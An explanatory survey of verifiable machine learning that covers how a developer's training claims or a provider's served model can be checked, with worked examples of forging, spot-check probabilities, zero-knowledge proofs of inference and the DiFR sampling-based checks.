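# Proof of learning and verifiable machine learning: certifying that a model was trained as claimed

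## What a certificate of training has to show

Verifiable machine learning is the study of how one party can check another's claim about a machine-learning computation without trusting the claimant. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by whether the stage being checked is training a model, testing it, or running it to get an answer (inference).

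A developer might release a model and claim to have trained it on licensed text, by a published method, with a given amount of computation. Everyone else receives a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody has a reliable way to reconstruct the training history from those numbers. Berghoff (2020), of the German Federal Office for Information Security, made this point in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. He worried that an attacker could slip manipulated examples into the training data, and that tests of the finished network would probably miss them because the space of possible inputs is far too large to search.

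Many people would still like to check the developer's statement. A company that pays a cloud provider to train a model wants the result of that training, not a cheaper substitute. A court may need to know whether a copyrighted book was in the data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspecting the dataset the developer hands over doesn't settle this, since the developer may have trained on a different one. Conference reviewers have the same difficulty with a large number of papers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) puts this year's submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, at 60,000, and a reviewer who doubts a result would have to repeat an expensive training run.

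*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers government rules on total training computation or on dangerous training data. It observes that training for a criminal purpose takes the same hardware as training for a useful one, and that only the code and data differ. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) says that customers and regulators currently rely mostly on the developer's reputation.

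### One pass against a long chain

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the values from earlier units according to the weights and passes on a result. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the word trace for the full list of these intermediate values. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and it computes

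y = f(W, x)

where x is the input, W the weights and y the output. The weights stay fixed. A language model makes one such pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes.

Training changes the weights. In its simplest form it starts from initial weights W(0), usually random ones, and repeats a single rule:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), B(t))

W(t) stands for the weights after t updates. B(t) is the batch, the small set of training examples used in that step. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the batch. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises. η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each update therefore involves a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a change to the weights, and a large run has thousands or millions of updates. Most real runs also carry optimizer state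 from step to step, such as running averages of past gradients.

A model with one weight shows why the result of training depends on more than the list of data. The model outputs the same number W for every input, and its loss is half the average squared distance between W and the numbers in the batch. The gradient is then W minus the batch average. Suppose training starts at W(0) = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.5. A batch of 1 and 3 (average 2) moves the weight to 1, and a second batch of 4 and 6 (average 5) moves it to 3. If the same two batches are used in the opposite order, the weight ends at 2.25. A verifier therefore needs the order, the starting point and the settings as well as the data.

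The reverse inference, from a run's result to its data, is weaker. If a batch of 2 and 2 replaces the batch of 1 and 3, the average and the gradient stay the same, and the run again ends at exactly 3.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

People who ask for "proof of how a model was trained" may have any of these in mind:

1. The output claim: this model produced this output.
2. The procedure claim: these weights came from this procedure, meaning these starting weights, this code, these settings and this sequence of batches.
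3. The inclusion claim: the training run used this data.
4. The exclusion claim: the training run used no other data.
5. The property claim: the finished model has this property, for example 80% accuracy on a stated test.

Evidence for one claim often leaves the others unproven. A perfect proof of the output claim ties an answer to a particular weights file but doesn't show where the file came from. Such a proof is still useful. Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem how a user can confirm that the model in service is the one an auditor examined, which is an output claim.

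Proving that a training run used certain data does not prove that it used nothing else. A developer can show that licensed text went into the run and keep quiet about pirated text that also went in. Liu and Sharma therefore support two separate queries, one for whether a run used a sample and one for whether it did not. A regulator who requires safety examples in the training data needs the first. A benchmark's maintainers, who worry that the developer trained on the test questions, need the second.

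The procedure claim, if it covers every batch in order, establishes which data were used in the run. It nearly rules out the use of any other data, but the run may have started from somebody else's finished model, which could have learned from data that aren't on the new run's list. In the extreme case, which Choi and colleagues mention, a dishonest developer declares the final weights to be the initial ones.

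None of this establishes a property of the trained model. Berghoff states that his scheme shows which data went into training, but not whether somebody had tampered with those data beforehand. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), a paper on removing data from trained models, points out that a model which never saw an offending work may still generate infringing or private material, so a judge who cares about the output can't rely on the training data alone.

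The batch of 2 and 2 above is a small example of what researchers call forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two datasets as forgeable for a given model if a developer could feasibly reach the same weights from either of them, up to a small error per step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proved that such pairs exist for training on small batches, under assumptions about data collection that it describes as realistic. A company asked to delete someone's records could therefore hand over a complete history of arithmetically correct updates in which those records never appear, even though the model was trained on them.

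Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to real models, where a forger has to match a gradient with an entry for every weight rather than the single number in the toy model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forging unrealistic in fixed-point arithmetic, and other work that argued forging is difficult and detectable. Its own analysis covers linear regression and one-layer networks, where the volume of the set of data that would serve a forger shrinks roughly in proportion to the permitted error ε. This gives a verifier some assurance, but less if they have to allow a larger error. Even when the permitted error is tiny, the finished weights don't logically determine the data, so a certificate for the inclusion or exclusion claim has to draw on something recorded before or during training.

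### The vocabulary of proofs

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ in colour. Ben takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the balls differ in colour, but if they are identical she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

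Ann is the prover, who makes a claim, and Ben is the verifier, who checks it without trusting her. In machine learning the prover is usually the developer or cloud provider. The game has the two properties that Thaler, in *Verifiable Computing*, requires of any such system. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability, which in this game is all but one time in a million. Some systems are sound against any prover, while others, called arguments, are sound only against a prover with realistic computing power, who cannot, for instance, break the underlying cryptography.

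Ben also never finds out which ball is red. A proof like this, which convinces the verifier of a statement and reveals nothing else, is called a zero-knowledge proof. ZKProof, an effort to standardize the technique, describes it as a way to prove mathematical statements while keeping the supporting data confidential. In model training, that data would be the weights or the training text, which the developer may be unwilling or legally unable to show.

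A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it takes much less work than the original computation. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. That proof is succinct but not zero-knowledge, since it reveals the factors. Peng and colleagues count easy checking among the main attractions of cryptographic proofs for machine learning, because the client typically outsourced the work for lack of hardware. The prover usually has to do much more computation than the verifier.

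Nearly every scheme also needs a way to stop the prover from changing its claims later. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its dataset on Monday and reveal the dataset on Friday, and anyone can confirm that it is the same dataset. The published hash is called a commitment. Someone could still guess the contents and check the guess by hashing it, so a developer who wants to keep them secret mixes in a random number before hashing.

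Checking a single hash requires the whole file. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, avoids this. For eight batches of training data, the developer hashes each batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, going from eight values to four, then two, then a single root, which serves as the commitment to all eight batches. The developer can later show that batch 3 was among them by revealing it and three neighbouring hashes, one per level, from which the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The other seven batches stay private. For a million batches, the path has about 20 hashes. Berghoff's scheme stores the training record in such a tree and has the developer sign the root.

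A commitment fixes the contents of a file but doesn't show how the file was produced or used. A developer can commit to weights it stole, or to a dataset it never used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise distinguishes reporting a hash of the final model from proving that a particular training process took place. Proving the process requires further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation, a training log that somebody can partly replay (proof of learning), a protocol for establishing which data produced the weights (proof of training data), or a signed statement by the hardware about the code it is running (attestation).

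The definition by Choi and colleagues requires the verifier to accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δ's are well below one half. Liu and Sharma set a stricter requirement for honest records, which their verifier must accept with probability 1. The reason to allow a lower probability is the arithmetic inside the chips.

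### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and they round after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Around 100 million, neighbouring representable numbers lie 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. It follows that

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

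(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

with the same three numbers in both lines. On paper the order of addition is irrelevant; on a chip it can change the answer.

Training consists largely of very long sums. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary processor may add the terms one after another, while a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in a pattern specific to that hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the standard software libraries also choose among many versions of matrix multiplication, depending on the chip and the shape of the matrices. It adds that the specialized multiplication units in successive NVIDIA generations round their intermediate results differently, in ways the official documentation doesn't describe.

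Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a computation repeatable on one machine. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn stress that an outside checker needs a stronger guarantee, that the computation gives the same bits on different hardware. Without it, a checker who faithfully follows the developer's recipe with the same data and code will end up with slightly different weights.

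During inference, such a discrepancy can spread only within one forward pass or one answer. During training, it changes the weights W(t+1), which the next gradient depends on, so the error carries into every later step. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that both training and inference are sometimes extremely sensitive to floating-point non-associativity.

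A verifier that requires identical weights will reject honest developers whose chips add numbers in a different order, which weakens completeness. Allowing a margin of error weakens soundness, because a dishonest developer can try to hide false updates inside it. The margin also makes forging easier, since the forger only has to match the weights approximately.

### How much a spot check catches

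The obvious test is to repeat the whole training run, but this takes as much computation as the original. Choi and colleagues note that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. Many schemes therefore check only a random sample of training steps.

Suppose the verifier checks each step independently with probability p, and k of the steps in the record are false. Any one false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

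1 − (1 − p)^k

| False steps (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. At p = 1%, the verifier will almost certainly catch someone who fakes most of a long run but miss someone who fakes a single step. To catch a single false step with 95% probability, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run, which is hardly less work than replaying all of it.

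The formula assumes that checking a false step always exposes it, which the rounding problem means is not guaranteed. It also requires the developer to commit to its record before learning which steps the verifier will check. Otherwise, the developer can carry out those steps honestly and cheat on others. In an example from Berghoff, an attacker falsifies five of 2,500 training segments and the verifier checks 50. The attacker goes undetected about 90% of the time.

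He also describes a way around the count. If the record consists of segments between checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), an attacker can report an ordinary number of steps for one segment but run many more, training on a large amount of poisoned data. The formula counts this as one false segment. A verifier could favour checking segments where the weights changed unusually much. The attacker can then spread the change over neighbouring segments, but this makes those segments false too, which raises k.

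Whether these odds are acceptable depends on the claim and on who might cheat. Shavit considers a company or state that will break a rule only if it expects to look compliant afterwards, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. A 63% risk of exposure may well deter it. The odds are much worse for an exclusion claim, because a little data can do a lot of damage. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss such a small change, and they aim their tests at developers who misreport a substantial fraction of the data.

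## Cryptographic proofs of inference

A random spot check leaves most of a computation unexamined. A cryptographic proof of inference covers every operation in a forward pass. The usual setting is a cloud service whose customer pays for a large model and worries that the provider is running a cheaper one. Peng and colleagues express the provider's claim as an equation, which in the notation used above is

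f(W, x) − y = 0

The customer knows the input x and the output y, and the provider keeps the weights W secret. The provider has to show that it knows weights that produce y from x, without revealing them.

### Turning a network into exact arithmetic

Proof systems use arithmetic in a finite field instead of floating-point arithmetic. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results that wrap around at p as the hours do on a clock. If p is 101, −3 becomes 98, and 7 + 98 = 105 wraps around to 4, the right answer to 7 − 3.

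To represent fractions, the provider multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, a format called fixed point. At a scale of 256, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187, which stands for about 0.7305. Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales, so after a matrix product the provider has to divide by 256 and round again, and the proof has to cover that rounding. The prime must be large enough that the long sums inside a layer never wrap around. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proof systems that rely on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, while some recent systems use 31 to 64 bits.

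Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so machines that do the computation correctly always get the same result, even if they add the numbers in a different order. However, the proof then applies to the rounded model rather than the original.

The provider then commits to the rounded weights. Most systems treat the weights as values of a polynomial and use a polynomial commitment. A plain hash isn't enough because the verifier will later need values calculated from the weights. The provider can open the commitment at any point the verifier chooses, which means revealing the polynomial's value there with short evidence that it matches the commitment. Since the weights stay the same between queries, the provider only has to commit to them once.

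Some polynomial commitments depend on public parameters generated from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge openings. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, generated such parameters themselves for their benchmarks, and they warn that a real service would need parameters from a trustworthy ceremony. Other commitments don't require such a secret, though a large quantum computer could break some of them.

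### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that C = AB, with

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For r = (1, 2):

Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)

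A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 50·2) = (63, 143)

The two results match. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the verifier rejects the claim. The vector r = (1, 0) would miss this error because it multiplies the second column of C by zero. But if the verifier draws the entries of r at random from a field of p elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

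Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, while checking the product with Freivalds' algorithm takes 3n². At n = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

To check a matrix product with a random vector, the verifier needs all three matrices, and one of them usually contains the secret weights. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment alone doesn't let an auditor multiply hidden weights by a random vector.

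The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, gets around this. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum, and at the end the verifier needs just one value from each matrix's polynomial. The prover supplies those values by opening commitments. The bottom-right entry of C is a very short sum, 3·6 + 4·8 = 50, and the protocol handles it as follows:

1. Both parties replace the row (3, 4) with the polynomial a(z) = 3 + z, which equals 3 at z = 0 and 4 at z = 1. Likewise, b(z) = 6 + 2z replaces the column (6, 8). The claim is now that a(0)·b(0) + a(1)·b(1) = 50.
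2. The prover multiplies the polynomials and sends q(z) = 18 + 12z + 2z². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random value for z, say 5, and calculates q(5) = 128.
4. The prover opens the commitments at that point, which gives a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16. Their product is 128, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims 51 has to send a different polynomial in the second step, for example 18 + 13z + 2z², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. At z = 5 this polynomial gives 133, but the openings still multiply to 128. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p, which is negligible for a 256-bit prime.

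Longer sums need more variables. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, give the general rule for a claim that a polynomial h in m variables adds up to H over all combinations of zeros and ones:

H = Σ h(b₁, …, b_m)

In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable free, sums over the others and sends the resulting polynomial q₁. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H and picks a random r₁, and q₁(r₁) becomes the claimed sum for the next round. Each round fixes one variable and halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. A single run covers every entry of C because, before the first round, the verifier picks a random weighted combination of the rows and columns, much as Freivalds' check does with r.

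### Lookup tables for nonlinear functions

Between matrix products, a language model applies functions that aren't built from additions and multiplications. Softmax, for instance, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. GELU is a smooth curve that flattens negative inputs towards zero. Expressing these functions as field arithmetic would take a great deal of computation.

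Most systems use lookup tables for nonlinear functions. The prover and verifier agree in advance on a list of permitted input-output pairs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. For the exponential in softmax, these cover inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of about 0.00024. For GELU, the average relative error is 0.026%.

The prover must then show that every pair it used appears in the table, which is the job of a lookup argument. In a common version, each permitted pair gets a code number t, and the prover commits to the number of times m that it used each one. If the codes of the pairs it actually used are a₁, a₂ and so on, the verifier tests whether

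Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

at a random value of X. Suppose the table has codes 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 4 and 1. Both sides then equal 2/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 1). If the prover had used a forbidden pair with code 5, the left side would contain the term 1/(X − 5), which no choice of counts can reproduce on the right. Both sides are long sums, so sumcheck can handle them too.

### Chaining the layers

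The proof must show that each layer's input is the previous layer's output, since a prover could otherwise prove each layer correctly on inputs of its own choosing. Many systems use a method called GKR, after the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which works backwards from the output. The verifier evaluates the polynomial that encodes the claimed output at a random point. One run of sumcheck turns the result into a claim about the values in the layer before, and further runs move the claim back layer by layer until it reaches the input. The verifier can check the input directly, and the prover opens its commitment for the weights it used along the way.

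Wang, Sanjaya and colleagues split the network into pieces and prove each one separately. The prover commits to the values that pass from one piece to the next. The proofs on both sides of a boundary must use the same commitment, so the prover can't output one set of values from a piece and use a different set as input to the next. Different processors can then prove the pieces, or one processor can prove them in turn if memory is short.

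The prover usually sends a file that anyone can check later, instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. To do this, it uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces each of the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything sent so far. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes random masking values into its commitments and messages. Some implementations, including Lim and Yong's, skip this step, so a proof of inference isn't automatically private.

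Finally, the verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the sums and openings, and confirms that the commitment to the weights matches the one the provider published.

### What the systems have achieved

In 2017, SafetyNets applied sumcheck to small neural networks that used squaring as their nonlinear function, which is ordinary arithmetic and needs no lookup table. zkCNN, from 2021, produced zero-knowledge proofs for convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* later claimed the first practical method for producing proofs that can be checked afterward, without exchanging messages with the prover, for models at the scale of ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark.

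Language models are much larger, but general-purpose tools can handle the smaller ones. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports taking 599 seconds to prove an inference by GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. An older tool, ZKML, took an hour on the same hardware. Specialized systems can handle larger models. *zkLLM* (2024) runs its prover on a graphics processor and proves an inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In training research, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reuses zkLLM's code to certify what a finished model achieves. *zkGPT* (2025) reduces the computation needed to prove the nonlinear layers and uses a circuit that more processors can work on at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated answer rather than a single forward pass.

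The table lists results that the people who ran the tests describe as covering complete models. The hardware and input lengths differ too much to rank the results.

| System | Who reports it | Model and task | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | its developers | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | under 200 kB | – |
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
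| zkGPT | its developers | GPT-2, one pass | 21.8 s | – | – |
| zkGPT | Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 147.7 s | – | – |
| ZKTorch | its developers | GPT-2 | 599 s | – | 12 s |
| DeepProve | Xia and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters, 64-token prompt and 512-token answer | 1,319 s | 18.1 MB | 3.9 s |

Researchers disagree about whether the zkLLM and zkGPT results belong in such a table. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as work on particular components, such as softmax, and zkGPT as a partial proof of concept for a single token. They are promoting a competing system, but independent measurements of zkLLM also give some reason for caution. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public version of zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. For all 32 layers, that would be about 25 minutes, nearly twice the 15 minutes zkLLM's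 developers report for a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues used a slower version of the same graphics card and made-up weights, and they don't treat this as a proper replication. Even so, the 15-minute figure is best read as the developers' own result.

DeepProve came closer to its reported speed, in a more closely matched test. On a similar processor, Xia and colleagues proved 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 its developers had reported for the same setting. But they couldn't run a 7-billion-parameter model on it, and even the 270-million-parameter model needed 260 GB of memory for a 1,024-token prompt.

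Speeds in tokens per minute are also hard to compare, because they depend on how much text each proof covers. Gailly and colleagues report up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used the same proving code on GPT-2 with an input of only 16 tokens, and the proof took 104 seconds, or about 9 tokens a minute. Much of the proving time goes to handling the weights, which the prover has to do however short the text is. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by a factor of only about 1.8, while moving from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 Large raised it fivefold. Proving long inputs, or several requests together, therefore takes less time per token. Lim and Yong put twelve requests into one proof for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and this took 6.5 times less proving time than twelve separate proofs would have.

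#### Partial proofs, projections and vendor claims

NanoZK's proofs are small, at about 7 kB per layer and roughly 83 kB for a 12-layer model. But Wang measured complete transformer blocks (the repeating unit of a language model) only up to a width of 128, where proving one block took 94 seconds. At a width of 256, the combined circuit exceeded the machine's 64 GB of memory, and GPT-2's blocks have a width of 768. The published figure of about 14 minutes for a GPT-2-sized model is a projection that assumes a graphics processor proves the blocks one after another.

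zkComposer's contribution is a way to speed up existing systems. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. By splitting the proof into pieces, they made it up to 6.84 times faster on GPT-2, and up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN on image models. Proving the pieces one at a time cut the peak memory for GPT-2 by a factor of up to 8.1. These are measured results for complete proofs, but the gain depends on having many processor cores, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

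The largest model in this literature is Llama-2-70B. Lim and Yong committed to the intermediate values of all 163 chunks of one inference but proved only five chunks, which took 21 minutes. The proof was 4.34 MiB and took 46 seconds to verify. It can't replace a full proof, because their random selection would include a single false interior chunk less than 2% of the time.

In 2026, the company Attestable claimed that it could prove 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one graphics processor. That is about 37 times DeepProve's reported speed for Gemma 3, on a model more than 100 times larger. The software company noze noted in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that Attestable labelled its benchmarks alpha and, as of 12 August, had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the benchmarks. The claim may be right, but there is not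 yet any way to tell whether the proofs are sound.

#### Where the time goes

In published tests, proving an inference takes far longer than running it. Sanjaya and colleagues' zkGPT proof took over 1,500 times as long as generating the response on the same machine. In Xia and colleagues' zkLLM tests, proving a layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

Proving is slow partly because graphics processors are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while a single multiplication of 256-bit field elements takes many smaller operations. The prover also has to recompute the intermediate values in the field and commit to many of them. In the zkLLM tests, opening commitments took the largest share of proving time with 1,024 tokens (36%), and recomputing the intermediate values took the largest share with 2,048 tokens (44%). Many hardware designs speed up only one operation, so they may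 reduce total proving time by less than their benchmarks suggest.

### What an accepted proof establishes

Gong, Liu and Li (2026) define the guarantee precisely in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. The public statement contains the model's architecture, the input x, the output y and the commitment to the weights. The verifier should accept exactly when there are weights W that match the commitment and make that architecture turn x into y. This assumes the prover can't break the underlying cryptography.

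The proof applies to the fixed-point model, which can differ noticeably from the original. Lim and Yong's first fixed-point version of a 1.1-billion-parameter model produced nonsense because the conversion limited an important set of intermediate values to 12 bits. Raising the limit to about 24 bits repaired the model, which then chose the same next token as the floating-point version in about 85% of 334,705 test positions. By contrast, Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, and Wang found that his lookup tables had almost no effect on how well a model predicts text. The loss depends on the conversion, so a customer would want it measured for the particular model on offer.

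A provider could also run the floating-point model for its customers and the fixed-point model only for the proofs. The proof would then cover an output that the customer may not have received. The guarantee applies to the service only if the provider returns the fixed-point model's output.

The written constraints must also match the intended calculation. Lim and Yong's software permits a small range of results in the normalization steps, which rescale the values inside the network, and they haven't proved that every result in this range leads to the same output. Xia and colleagues found a more serious gap in the reworked zkLLM code, which didn't tie the weight values to the proved claim, so a proof still passed after they altered the weights. These faults are in an encoding or a program rather than the mathematics, but they still affect a customer who relies on the proof.

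Even when the proof system is sound and the program is correct, a proof doesn't establish which model the commitment represents. If a provider publishes a commitment to weights that nobody else has seen, a proof shows only that the provider committed to some suitable weights. Gong and colleagues found that, in this situation, a valid proof for a model of a declared size doesn't show that the provider did as much computation as that size suggests.

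The remedy is to connect the commitment to a model that somebody knows. If the model's weights are public, anyone can convert them by the published rules and recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, an auditor who has examined them could do this and publish the result. Customers could then confirm that each answer came from the audited model, as long as they trust the auditor and the rounding rules.

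Even an inference proof tied to a known model takes the weights W in f(W, x) = y as given. A proof of how the weights were trained would have to cover the gradients and updates that produced them.

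## Checking inference by recomputing a sample

A customer who has the same weights as the provider can check the provider's outputs without a cryptographic proof. They can send some ordinary queries, rerun them on a machine they trust and compare the results. Each check takes no more computation than another run of the model, which is far less than a proof requires.

Rounding makes this check difficult because results differ slightly between machines even when no one cheats, and in text generation a slight difference can grow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always picked the highest-scoring token, and still produced 80 different answers. Once two runs pick different tokens, everything after that point can differ, so comparing finished answers isn't much use.

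Instead, the verifier feeds the provider's answer through its own copy of the model and checks, at each position, what the model would have written next given the provider's text so far. This keeps the two runs aligned. It is also faster than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training project that used strangers' computers, gives a figure of up to 100 times. The speedup presumably depends on how efficiently the provider generates text.

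### Token-DiFR

A language model's forward pass ends in a list of scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The software then picks the next token partly at random. In a common method, known as Gumbel-Max sampling, it adds noise to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

total(i) = ℓ(i) + T · g(i)

Here ℓ(i) is the logit of token i, g(i) is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. Computers produce such noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. If the provider and the verifier share a seed, almost nothing about the choice is left to chance. Token-DiFR, short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference, uses this as follows:

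1. The provider answers a prompt using an agreed seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives it logits for every position.
3. It regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token it would have picked.
4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of its own. The difference is the divergence score, which is zero if the tokens match. The verifier caps very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate.
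5. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those of runs known to be honest.

Suppose T = 1 and the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. If the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.6, and the verifier expects "dog". A provider that returned "cat" gets a score of 0.3, the gap between the top two totals. Rounding can flip a near tie, but it seldom produces a gap that large. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, about one in a thousand tokens from an honest provider scored above 0.12.

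Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, mainly against quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A provider might advertise 16-bit weights but serve 4-bit ones. About 92% of the tokens from the 4-bit Llama matched the verifier's choice, compared with 99% in honest runs. The verifier therefore learns very little from a single token and needs to average over hundreds or thousands.

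The shared seed also prevents an easy way to cheat. Without the seed, the verifier can use cross-entropy to measure how likely the provider's tokens are under the reference model. A quantized model picks slightly less likely tokens on average, but the provider can hide this by lowering the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 for the 4-bit model, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

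### Activation-DiFR

Two versions of a model can compute noticeably different intermediate values, or activations, and still pick the same token. Comparing activations therefore gives the verifier evidence even when the tokens match. In a modern language model, the full list of activations for one token has at least 4,096 numbers, so Activation-DiFR compresses it to reduce the amount of data sent.

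Both parties use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows, where k is far smaller than the number of activations. The provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the result, f = Pa, as a fingerprint. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

This works because random projections roughly preserve the distances between long lists of numbers, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If the original activations are far apart, their short fingerprints usually are too.

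Karvonen and colleagues measure how well these tests work by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a batch of tokens from a dishonest run has a higher divergence score than a batch from an honest run. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A verifier also cares about false accusations, so the last column below gives a stricter AUC, calculated using only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest batches would fail. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models. The 8-bit cache is a milder form of quantization that affects only the values the model stores from earlier tokens.

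| Change by the provider | Test | Tokens | AUC | Strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| 8-bit cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | over 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

Activation-DiFR thus detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from just two output tokens. At the stricter standard it needs about four.

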